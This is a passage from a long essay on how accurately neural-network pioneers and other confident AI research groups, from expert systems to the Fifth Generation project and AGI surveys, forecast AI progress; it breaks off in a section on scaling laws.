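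In May 2014, when language research had not yet switched to systems that learn the whole task from data, Yann LeCun predicted that it would. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he observed that speech, handwriting and object recognition had already switched, and said that this was "bound to happen" in language too. Machine translation switched within about three years, and most other work on language followed after 2018. The successes in these fields are not independent, because a method that can learn features from one kind of complicated data will probably work on others. But researchers in each field had spent years designing features by hand and expected to continue, so the forecast is more impressive than one borne out by a single lucky contest.

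The group's belief that machines can in principle do what people do has also held up well. The founders and most of the group's rivals in AI shared it, so the group deserves no special credit for it.

### Two dinners

Two bets made at Bell Laboratories, recorded on a sheet of paper dated 14 March 1995, show what people on both sides expected. The bets were between Larry Jackel, who ran the department where LeCun worked, and Vladimir Vapnik, who worked in the same department and was the leading proponent of support vector machines. Each bet was for a fancy dinner, and LeCun signed as witness.

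- Jackel bet that by March 2000 people would understand why large neural networks do well on large datasets, meaning that somebody would have stated clear mathematical conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, and added that if he worked out the theory himself, he would win anyway.
- Vapnik bet that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel bet that somebody would.

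Each man lost the bet he had proposed. Jackel had hoped for bounds that guarantee a limit on how much a program's error on new examples can exceed its error on the training examples. In 2000, nobody had useful bounds for large networks. In 2014, LeCun still described the theory of deep learning as wide open, and said that every known bound, including those for support vector machines, was useless in practice.

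Vapnik lost his bet that nobody would still be using neural networks by 2005. Most of his colleagues had given up on them by then, but banks had not. Several were still using LeCun's neural network cheque readers nine years later, according to Piatetsky's *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (2014).

The interview also describes the technical disagreement behind the bets. A program with enough adjustable weights can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones. Vapnik liked support vector machines because he could control this danger and prove things about it, and he worried that neural networks couldn't control it as well. LeCun thought that control mattered less than being able to compute a very complicated function with limited computation. For example, a chair shown in 100 positions, at five sizes, from twelve angles and in five kinds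 of light can appear in 30,000 combinations. A program that compares whole pictures with stored examples needs an example close to each combination. A network with several layers can handle the variations in stages, finding edges first and then parts, so it doesn't need to have seen every combination.

LeCun was right about images. Vapnik did not concede. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) describes him challenging deep learning's ad hoc approach ten years after he lost his bet. He was still right that people didn't know why the networks worked. But he was wrong in 1995 to think that engineers would refuse to use something they couldn't explain, and Jackel was wrong to think that the explanation would come soon.

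### Preparing the layers one at a time

The group did worse at predicting how deep networks would be trained. From about 2006, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng, then at Stanford, believed that very deep networks needed unsupervised pre-training, which means learning from unlabelled data before backpropagation starts. They had good reason to look for such a method. Schmidhuber recounts in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) that by the late 1980s backpropagation could in principle train many layers but seemed to work only for shallow problems, and that additional hidden layers often brought no benefit. Many people took comfort in a theorem that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function. But the number of units needed may be enormous, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

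Pre-training went roughly like this:

1. Take a large collection of pictures without labels. Train one layer to turn each picture into a code from which a temporary extra layer can rebuild the picture.
2. Discard the temporary layer, keep the trained one, and convert all the pictures into codes.
3. Train a second layer on those codes in the same way, then a third on the second layer's codes, and so on.
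4. Add an output layer and train the whole network by backpropagation on the pictures that do have labels.

Each laboratory had its own version. Bengio's group in Montreal trained layers to rebuild a picture from a damaged copy. LeCun's group in New York wanted codes in which only a few units were active at once. Hinton's group in Toronto favoured models related to the Boltzmann machine, which LeCun admired but thought would not work at large scale.

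Researchers expected pre-training to help with two problems. The first was that the error signal fades as it passes back through the layers, so it would help if the early layers already detected something useful before the signal reached them. The second was that labels were scarce, while unlabelled pictures were plentiful. Hinton used to make the second point with arithmetic about the brain, which has about 10¹⁴ connections and lives for about 10⁹ seconds. To set those connections from experience, it would need about 100,000 pieces of information a second. Parents and teachers supply far fewer, so most of the learning must come from unlabelled sights and sounds.

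AlexNet, the winning network of 2012, used no pre-training, although by the same arithmetic it would seem to have had far too little labelled data. Choosing one label out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labelled training pictures supplied about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. AlexNet's designers expanded the data by adding shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that no unit can depend on particular others.

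They dealt with the fading signal mainly by changing the units. Older networks often used units whose output follows an S-shaped curve, and on the flat ends of the S a change in the input hardly affects the output. The hyperbolic tangent, a common choice, has a slope of only 0.07 at an input of 2, which shrinks the error signal at each layer just as small weights do. AlexNet's units gave zero for a negative input and otherwise passed the input on unchanged. Their slope is exactly 1 for positive inputs, so the error signal passes through them without shrinking.

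Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in their 2012 paper that they had left pre-training out of their network to simplify the experiments, and that they still expected it to help. This is better evidence of what they believed than any later interview, because they wrote it before they knew the outcome. LeCun told Mitchell that the whole group had been "obsessed" with unsupervised learning and was surprised to find it could do without it. In February 2014 he told Piatetsky that many practical applications used purely supervised training, not very different from that of the late 1980s. Pre-training still helped where there were few labels, for example in detecting pedestrians.

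LeCun credits the pre-training results of 2006 and 2007 with renewing other researchers' interest in neural networks. Pre-training therefore probably helped bring about the breakthrough, even though it turned out to be unnecessary for it.

### The idea comes back in text

In 2014, when the group's expectations about pre-training looked wrong, LeCun said that everyone agreed "the future is in unsupervised learning" and that people believed it was essential for language and video. This proved correct for language. A modern language model first learns to predict missing or following words in a huge amount of text, and only later is trained to answer questions or carry out tasks. Nobody has to label the text, because the word being predicted is itself the right answer. Researchers now usually call this self-supervised learning.

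Two influential systems established the method in 2018. Google's BERT learned to fill in missing words, and OpenAI's GPT learned to predict the next one. LeCun counts BERT as a denoising autoencoder, a program that restores damaged input, so it descends from the method Bengio's laboratory preferred. But the reason for pre-training had changed. In 2007 its advocates wanted to overcome backpropagation's difficulties with deep networks. Language models use backpropagation on all the layers together from the start, and researchers pre-train them because the models gain most of their knowledge that way.

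LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* that he also had not expected self-supervised learning to succeed mainly in language, and was surprised that such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text. He had worked for at least ten years on predicting what happens next in a video, because he thought a program that could do this would have to learn how the physical world works.

LeCun's explanation is that text offers a limited number of choices. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments can give each one a probability and be partly right. A small grey picture of 100 by 100 points, with 256 possible shades for each point, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, too many for any program to list a probability for each. LeCun and others therefore turned from predicting every detail of a picture to predicting a summary of it. He told Mitchell that features learned this way,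 without labels, have recently begun to give better results than supervised training even on images.

How well the group predicted the route depends on how broadly one words the claim. The narrow claim that deep networks need pre-training before backpropagation can work was false, but the broader claim that machines will learn most of what they know from unlabelled data looks true, at least for language. People who have held a broad belief for thirty years can usually find a version of it that came true, so the narrow claim is the fairer test, because the researchers acted on it and it could have been proved wrong.

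### Few dates, and some late ones

Dated forecasts by Hinton, Bengio or LeCun from before 2012 are very hard to find. Unlike the founders of AI, who publicly predicted when machines would gain particular abilities, the connectionists of the 1990s and 2000s mostly tried to persuade reviewers that their method deserved another look. The 1995 bets have dates, but they concern the theory and popularity of methods more than what machines would be able to do. Nobody can therefore calculate how far off the group was, although this is possible for Simon or Good.

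The best clue to what these researchers privately expected is what surprised them. Hinton told VentureBeat that he had thought neural machine translation would take "many more years" than it did. The advance came in 2014 from people he knew well. His former student Sutskever, by then at Google, trained a very large network that translated sentences about as well as the older methods did. A few months later Bengio's laboratory got comparable results from much smaller networks by adding attention, a mechanism that lets the network pick out the relevant words of the original for each word it writes. LeCun, at Facebook, could hardly believe that a network could tell apart the faces of a million people.

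In these cases the believers expected slower progress than occurred, the opposite of the founders' error. The entry filter described earlier would have made their forecasts too early, so it doesn't seem to have worked the same way on this group. One possible reason is that someone who took up an unfashionable method in 1972 or 1980 couldn't have been counting on quick success. At its lowest points, the field may have attracted and kept people who were sure the approach was right and were willing to wait for results.

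The evidence for this is weak, though, because the interviewer was looking back on a decade of success and asked what had gone faster than expected. Nobody was recording the advances that the same people had expected by 2000 but didn't get. LeCun once hoped that video would lead to machines that understand the world, and he is still working on it.

### "Always knew"

The 2022 article reports that Hinton "always knew" the revolution was coming. He said that he and others "were convinced this had to be the future". LeCun recalled having very little doubt that people would eventually adopt techniques like those of the 1980s and 1990s. Both men were describing their earlier expectations after the field had succeeded, and such memories are known to be unreliable.

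Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was and how confidently they had predicted it. For a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow before he went. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their estimates. The students tended to misremember giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. Once people know an outcome, they easily recall the reasons for expecting it, and less easily the reasons against it.

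A researcher who was 60% sure of neural networks in 1998 could sincerely remember having been 95% sure. LeCun's recollections about self-driving cars show how hard such memories are to check. In May 2014 he named self-driving cars among the biggest applications of machine learning in the coming decade. In 2022 he said that other people had underestimated the problem, and that he "knew it was hard and would take a long time". The two views are compatible, since ten years is a long time, but a reader of the 2014 answer would hardly have taken it as a warning.

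He says something similar about recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. The transformer, the current design, has since replaced them. In *Learning Abstractions* he recalls that many of his colleagues suspected recurrent networks would not go very far. In 2014 he had said only that the work on them was interesting.

Recollections of surprise deserve more trust than recollections of foresight. Hinton remembers that he did not see the advance in translation coming, although hindsight bias would have pushed him towards remembering that he did. Both he and LeCun have said that deep learning's success went beyond their wildest dreams. They could still have been convinced of the direction, but these remarks suggest that what they "always knew" did not include how much would happen or how soon.

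Even perfectly accurate memories of certainty would say little about the group's judgement, because most of the doubters had left by the 2000s.

### Forecasts made in public

After 2012, journalists and conference organisers began to ask neural network researchers for predictions. The table lists the predictions they gave with a date or a range.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
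| LeCun, 2014: the biggest applications of the coming decade will include natural dialogue systems, self-driving cars and robots | 2024 | Right about dialogue systems; driverless taxis in a few cities by the deadline; robots far behind |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or possibly 2026 | Right for some kinds of finding on some scans; wrong about the profession |
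| Hinton, 2023: AI will be more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years | 2028–2043 | Open |
| LeCun, 2025: a new type of AI design will emerge in three to five years | 2028–2030 | Open |

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but not yet looked down. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten.

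Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and following Hinton's advice would have made a shortage worse. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025.

Part of the explanation is that radiologists spend only a minority of their time reading scans. In a study Mousa cites, the figure was 36%, with the rest going to things like talking to other doctors and supervising examinations. If software halved the reading time and changed nothing else, it would save 18% of a radiologist's time. The same staff could then handle about 22% more scans, and if doctors ordered that many more, the hospital would need the same number of radiologists. Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition,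 but his forecast about jobs depended mostly on other things, such as how radiologists spend their time and how many scans doctors order.

Hinton told Lohr that his 2016 prediction about radiology was too broad and that he had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Simon defended his chess prediction in much the same way in 1998, but an accurate date would have been even more useful to a medical student choosing a specialty in 2016 than to Simon's audience.

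In 2023 Hinton revised a much larger forecast, about when AI would become more intelligent than people. He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. That May, when he left Google, he put it at 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". One reason was the ability of the newest language models. Another was that thousands of copies of the same network can each study different material and then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights, while people can only pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing.

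Hinton had changed his mind in making this argument. The year before, he had told VentureBeat that he was "pretty convinced" almost all AI computation would eventually run on analogue hardware, where no two machines are exactly alike and weights can't be copied from one to another. His prediction about hardware may still come true, since he gave no date.

He has kept to his new estimate so far. In June 2026 TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), a Taiwanese account of a talk in New York, reported his prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence within his lifetime. He was 78, and a man of that age can expect to live about another ten years, so his prediction implies a date around the mid-2030s, well inside the range he gave in 2023. If that date is roughly right, his earlier forecast for AI as a whole was decades too late, although his forecast for radiology was too optimistic.

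### The winners disagree

LeCun told Mitchell that when he first met Hinton in 1985, they could finish each other's sentences. They now agree that human-level AI is possible but disagree about almost everything else that matters for forecasting it.

LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he doesn't think language models will get them there. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up" language models with more computing power, more data and larger networks. Many people who expect human-level AI soon could accept that, since laboratories also keep changing their methods. His stronger claim is that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, as he told Fortune (2026) in January. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's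 bet that they will get there "complete BS".

At the World Economic Forum in January 2025 he gave four reasons, recorded in the Forum's *Debating Technology*. He said language models don't understand the physical world, have no persistent memory, can't reason and can't carry out complex planning. The claim about reasoning now looks wrong, because systems built on language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The claim about planning also looks doubtful. Bengio wrote in September 2026 that recent incidents had shown AI systems planning over days or weeks, according to Dong Jing's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

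LeCun answers such cases by distinguishing a pure language model, which writes one word after another, from systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them. He regards these systems as a primitive form of search and no longer pure language models. The distinction is real, but it makes his claim much less useful as a forecast. If every improved system stops counting as a language model, his claim that language models will not reach human level could hold even if the companies that build them reach that level with the improved systems.

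LeCun's argument is stronger when it concerns the physical world. A seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can usually clear the table and load the dishwasher on the first try. LeCun thinks people can do this because they have a world model, meaning an ability to predict the results of an action, which lets them try out plans in their heads. Such a model has to ignore most details. A driver needs to predict what the other cars will do but not how each leaf will move in the wind. LeCun's research aims at networks that learn which details to leave out. It is unclear whether a machine needs a world model to do the intellectual work of a scientist or a lawyer, but the progress of language models suggests that it can do much of that work without one.

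The three also disagree about the danger of AI. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate. Bengio told CBS News in November, "We're racing towards huge dangers". LeCun is not worried, according to the headline of Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

The three prizewinners disagree so much about how soon machines will match people, and what will happen then, that at least one of them must be badly wrong, even though all three were right about neural networks for forty years. The people who stayed in the field through the lean years were those who believed in neural networks, and that belief didn't require a view on either question. Their agreement about the method is therefore partly a result of this selection. On questions that played no part in the selection,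 they differ as much as other experts do.

LeCun sees a parallel with his earlier struggle. He complained to Mitchell that language models are "sucking the air out of the room", and that research communities get stuck in a way of thinking until the evidence against it becomes overwhelming. He has been in the minority and right before, which is some reason to listen to him. But in the 1990s he had networks that read cheques, while his opponents had a more satisfying theory. Now the people he disagrees with have the working systems and he has an argument about why they shouldn't get much further, which in that respect puts him closer to Vapnik's position in 1995 than to his own.

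## How many other confident groups in AI turned out wrong?

The founders and the neural network researchers are famous because of how their stories ended. To find out how often confident groups are right, we would need a list of them that someone compiled without looking at the results, and no such list exists. A rule for inclusion at least makes it harder to pick only the failures. A sensible rule counts a group if it is a named AI research community whose members have bet on the same approach and stated goals that others can check.

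At least four more groups fit this rule, though some only loosely: the builders of expert systems, Japan's Fifth Generation project, the Cyc project, and the brain-simulation researchers of Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. They are not a random sample either, because people still write about them.

### Expert systems

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules and applies them to one narrow task. The first commercial success was R1, which configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988 DuPont was using 100 expert systems that together saved about $10 million a year. R1 was far from typical, since DuPont's systems saved an average of about $100,000 each, one four-hundredth as much. The AI industry grew from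 a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Most of these believers promised programs that would match or beat specialists, not human-level AI. Muehlhauser found only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three rested on trends in computing power, not on expert systems. In 1984 Fortune described the believers' hope that doctors from several specialties would pool their knowledge in a system better than any doctor, but no set of hand-written rules achieved that.

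John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built R1, made a more modest forecast at a 1984 conference panel, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Someone in the audience said they couldn't see any working systems other than R1 and asked for examples. McDermott named several, though he admitted he didn't know how much the companies used most of them. He predicted that in a few more years the list would be long enough to spare everyone the embarrassment. He was right, since Digital alone had 40 systems in use four years later.

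But the boom ended, and in *AI: great expectations* (1988) the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that expert systems had recently entered a bust. Their rules described the world too simply, so the programs failed on cases the rules didn't cover, and broadening the rules had proved "frustratingly difficult". Dreyfus had described this problem in 1965 with his example of a horse allergic to goldenrod. Brooks still thought expert systems would last. When he republished the column in 2025, a reader replied that rule-based programs are common in business software but that nobody calls them expert systems any more.

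### The Fifth Generation

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build a new generation of computers. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading advocate of expert systems, helped make the project famous in America. In *The fifth generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) wrote that the machines would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. According to Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, the chairman of the project's main committee wrote that the machines' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being".

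The engineers' own target was narrower. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, relays an overview by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. The goal was a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. The project had committed to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. Given that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Carla's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the machine can infer that Anna is Carla's grandmother. Different processors can follow different lines of reasoning at once, so the designers expected a machine with many processors to be very fast.

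The project came close to this target. It took eleven years instead of ten and employed around 100 young engineers. It cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, records that one of the final machines had 512 processors. Furukawa's figures imply about 200,000 inferences a second for each processor, or about 102 million for the whole machine. The project therefore delivered about half the promised processors, at the bottom of the promised range of speeds. None of the founders' dated forecasts of what machines would do came as close.

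But the believers had also expected logic programming to turn out to be the better way to build computers. Shapiro (1992), who had designed one of the languages that influenced the project, wrote that people like him had hoped this would be beyond doubt within ten years, with commercial uses well on their way, but neither had happened. He thought one reason was that researchers had written the applications in an artificial setting, when the people who needed them should have written them.

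Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, who had worked with the project since 1986, asked what it had established. Stevens (1992), in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, gave these answers among others:

- Can a whole computing system run on logic programming and be useful? Yes.
- Are such systems so much easier to use that people will switch immediately? No.
- Does special hardware make knowledge-based programs faster than ordinary hardware does? No.
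- Will the world adopt such systems as a major alternative for non-numerical computing? Probably not.
- Did the project give Japan new visibility in computer science? "Absolutely yes."

The pace of processor improvement explains the answer about hardware. Furukawa reported that the project's processors became four times faster every three years. If ordinary processors improve at the same rate, a special design that takes three years to build must be more than four times faster than the ordinary processors available when work begins to be ahead when it first runs.

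Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, was much more positive, calling the project an outstanding success even though he put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". Bibel, a German logician, had shared the project's vision since 1979 and admitted that readers might think him biased. He argued that basic research needs many more years to produce benefits, and he was convinced that the troubles of conventional software would eventually persuade other computer scientists to adopt logic. More than thirty years later, most of them still write conventional software. Bibel also excused the project's grander goals, saying that its first report included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons and that the public mistook it for a target. If so, critics have judged the project partly on some statements that its engineers never meant as forecasts.

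Selection also occurred within the project. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted on researchers under 35 and picked most of them himself. According to Feigenbaum and McCorduck, a minority came from firms that expected the project to embarrass Japan internationally and had lent staff only under government pressure. These researchers asked whether the plan was far too ambitious. Within two months the majority sent a delegation to complain that the dissent was bad for morale, and Fuchi said he hoped to convert the doubters. The doubting firms were right about the commercial prospects. In June 1992 The New York Times reported that the project had failed to produce technology the Japanese industry wanted (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Fuchi said that people had first criticised him for being reckless and were now criticising him for failing to achieve such grand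 goals.

### Common sense and simulated brains

American companies responded to the Fifth Generation by founding a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and in 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc there. Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that a full glass has to stay upright. He planned to have his team write this knowledge down by hand, and he expected that after about ten years the program would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

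Cyc became a company in the mid-1990s and was still adding knowledge by hand decades later. By the late 2010s the work had taken more than 1,000 person-years and produced more than 20 million statements. Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it never became good enough at reading to replace the people who wrote its statements. Lenat worked on it until he died in 2023. By then language models had picked up a good deal of common sense from ordinary text that nobody had rewritten in logic. Lenat was right that programs needed common sense and could get most of it by reading, but wrong that they first needed a large foundation written by hand.

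Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project belonged to neuroscience more than to AI, so they fit the rule only loosely. They qualify because a working simulation of a whole human brain would presumably have human-level intelligence. Henry Markram started Blue Brain in Lausanne in 2005 to simulate brain tissue cell by cell. In July 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union then backed the larger Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

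In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. Some of the critics were competing for the same money, but they also knew how little anyone understood about the brain's wiring. The project ended in 2023 after spending roughly €600 million. It produced brain atlases and shared computing tools, but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 cells from a rat's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly 2.8 million times as many.

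### The warnings of the 1980s

Some believers in AI saw the disappointment of the late 1980s coming. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that the field was "being whipsawed by our history", as Muehlhauser quotes him. Winston said that when money was scarce, researchers had found themselves locked into ever greater exaggeration. He worried that a new fad would again raise romantic expectations and end in great disappointment. His account suggests that some of the field's early promises were partly sales talk, which would make them poor evidence of what researchers privately believed.

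The 1984 panel took up the same worry. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale University, described a worst case for the following five years, in which the American military's self-driving vehicles, the Fifth Generation and every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said that "some" called this the "AI Winter". Muehlhauser credits the panel with introducing the term, but McDermott's remark suggests that researchers were already using it.

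McDermott organised the discussion so that the field could prevent a winter, but he thought that even a milder version was unlikely. Most of the other speakers agreed with him:

- Ron Ohlander, from the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, expected some companies to fail but government funding to continue and probably grow. He put the chance of another cutback like the one that had hit speech research in the 1970s at "nil".
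- John McDermott argued that customers whose expectations were too high would become better informed, not walk away.
- B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected "an AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most pessimistic. He expected big companies to set up AI groups with hardly any trained people, lose patience with them, and complain to senior defence officials. Ohlander was right about the companies, but his own agency cut back on AI a few years later. The slump was not as bad as the worst case, but it was at least as bad as the milder version that Drew McDermott had thought unlikely.

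Schank had also learned from a failed forecast of his own. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do it in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, and added that fifty might not be enough. He stayed in the field and urged students to join him in doing basic research. He had lengthened his estimate at least fivefold without giving up the goal, so people who stay after a failure don't always keep their old timelines.

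The right lesson about methods was harder to learn. Brooks noticed in 1988 that old-timers, "immunized" by the neural network boom of the early 1960s, were less excited by the revival of neural networks than the new converts were. He had doubts too. It was sensible to be cautious about the next few years, but neural networks turned out to be the approach that worked.

### One winner among twenty

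Suppose that AI has had twenty confident groups, each with an independent 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If each group has a 30% chance, that figure rises to 99.9%. Either way, the field would very probably end up with a famous minority that had been right all along.

One group's success is therefore weak evidence of how often confident groups are right. Someone who considers the 10% and 30% success rates equally likely, and learns only that at least one group succeeded, should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to just 53%. If they had picked one group at random in advance and it had succeeded, they should raise it to 75%. If they had the full list and found exactly one success among the twenty, the lower rate would be about 40 times as likely as the higher one. How much we can learn from the neural network researchers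 depends on how we heard of them, and most people heard of them because they succeeded.

One objection is that the groups are not independent. Expert systems, the Fifth Generation and Cyc all relied on knowledge that people wrote down as facts and rules. Feigenbaum promoted two of them, and the consortium that housed Cyc was a response to the Fifth Generation. Suppose the twenty groups form four clusters of five, and each cluster is right or wrong as a whole. The chance of at least one success then falls to 34% at the 10% rate and 76% at the 30% rate, and learning of a success should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 69%. The true degree of dependence is probably between this case and full independence. Schank, in *The Current State Of AI*, complained in 1983 that laboratories kept their own best students and became so inbred that one laboratory's theories often had little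 to do with another's. Such laboratories make some of their mistakes separately, though their members have little chance to hear a different view.

The groups also had unequal evidence. Suppose one of the twenty has a 60% chance of success because it has something like LeCun's cheque readers, and each of the other nineteen has only a 5% chance. The average chance is below 8%, but the chance that at least one group succeeds is still 85%. If any do succeed, there is a 71% chance that the strong group is among them. The success of neural networks may therefore show that working systems deserve attention even when most experts dislike the method, but it doesn't make an equally confident group without such systems more credible.

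The failures don't settle the success rate either. None of the four groups in this section achieved its largest goal. If their outcomes were independent, all four would fail 66% of the time at the 10% rate and 24% of the time at the 30% rate, which favours the lower rate by less than three to one. If the groups were really testing only two separate ideas, hand-written knowledge and simulated brains, both would fail 81% of the time at the lower rate and 49% at the higher, which favours the lower rate by less than two to one.

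People also often exaggerate the spectacular failures they remember. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described the Fifth Generation as a multibillion-dollar effort to create a machine that could think and talk, though its government budget was about $417 million over eleven years. People tend to forget modest successes like R1, partly because companies stop calling a program AI once it works. One businessman told the 1984 panel that his firm was already trying to drop the term.

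Brooks has admitted to exaggerating a failure himself. In his 1988 column he wrote that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would simply talk to neural networks in English. In 2025 he went back to the paper he thought he had meant, by Bernard Widrow. Widrow had written that people would teach such machines by example, in "the language of men", but the passage set no deadline. He planned to connect about 1,500 adjustable weights to a computer the following year. A count of failed forecasts based on Brooks's original column would have included one that Widrow does not seem to have made.

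## Who has forecast AI better since 2010, the believers or everyone else?

Since about 2010, several groups with different degrees of commitment to human-level AI have put dates or probabilities on the same events, which hardly anyone did in 1957 or 1995. Many of their short-range forecasts can now be checked, but their long-range forecasts about human-level AI can't be checked yet.

### Twenty years apart

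AI Impacts estimated that researchers on general AI expected general AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did, but it based this on a small collection of published statements. Those made since 2000 include 13 from researchers on general AI, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from other people. The futurists were slightly more optimistic than the general-AI researchers, but with only six people in the group, one unusual answer can move the median a long way.

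AI Impacts inferred that most of the two-decade gap was due to the committed group's bias, an argument that depends on the groups' sizes. Suppose the 10 most hopeful of 100 researchers join the speciality, and their average forecast is 20 years earlier than that of the other 90. The average of all 100 is then 2 years from the majority's forecast and 18 years from the specialists', so the specialists seem to account for nine tenths of the gap. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures distance from average opinion, which is an error only if the profession as a whole is about right. If the profession expects AI too late, as the pool did in one version of the log-normal example, the specialists may be closer to the truth.

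The 2012–13 poll by Müller and Bostrom allows a cleaner comparison, because four groups answered the same questions about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) were the most committed to the goal. Those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI were often critical of large claims. The other two groups were members of a Greek professional association and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. The table gives each group's median answers.

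| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

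The AGI researchers' date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was about ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors, half the gap that AI Impacts had found. Their date for a 10% chance was practically the same as everyone else's. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow, with the AGI researchers far more confident that machines would soon go on to surpass every human in most professions. The poll's headline figure, a median 50% date of 2040 for all respondents, partly reflects who replied, since 72 of the 170 answers came from the AGI conferences.

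Respondents also ticked the approaches they thought would contribute most. Fewer chose neural networks (40%) than cognitive science (48%), although AlexNet, a neural network, had just won the ImageNet contest. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, expected human-level AI sooner than any of these groups did. In an interview on LessWrong in June 2011, he gave roughly human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. That December he wrote on his blog that his forecast was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. Both forecasts center on 2028, but a log-normal curve with that mean and peak reaches 90% in about 2036, fourteen years before the date he had given in June. In a 2023 interview he again gave a 50% chance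 by 2028. He was still much more consistent than Good, whose predicted date moved 16 years later over eight years.

None of these central dates has passed, but we can work out whose forecast will be closest for a given arrival date. Measured by ratio, the AGI researchers will have been closer than the most cited authors if the machines arrive before about 2044, and if the machines arrive before about 2033, Legg will have been closer still. The prediction markets that Sarma and colleagues describe centre on the 2030s, which favours the believers. But people who choose to trade on the arrival of AGI may be optimists themselves.

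### The belief in scaling

Legg has said that he chose his date because he expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially. Around 2020, several companies began working from a stronger version of this belief, that scaling would keep making AI models more capable without any fundamentally new ideas.

The best evidence for it came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020, most of them while working at OpenAI. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that falls as the model gives higher probability to the word that actually comes next. When neither data nor the size of the network was holding the model back, they found roughly that

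loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05).

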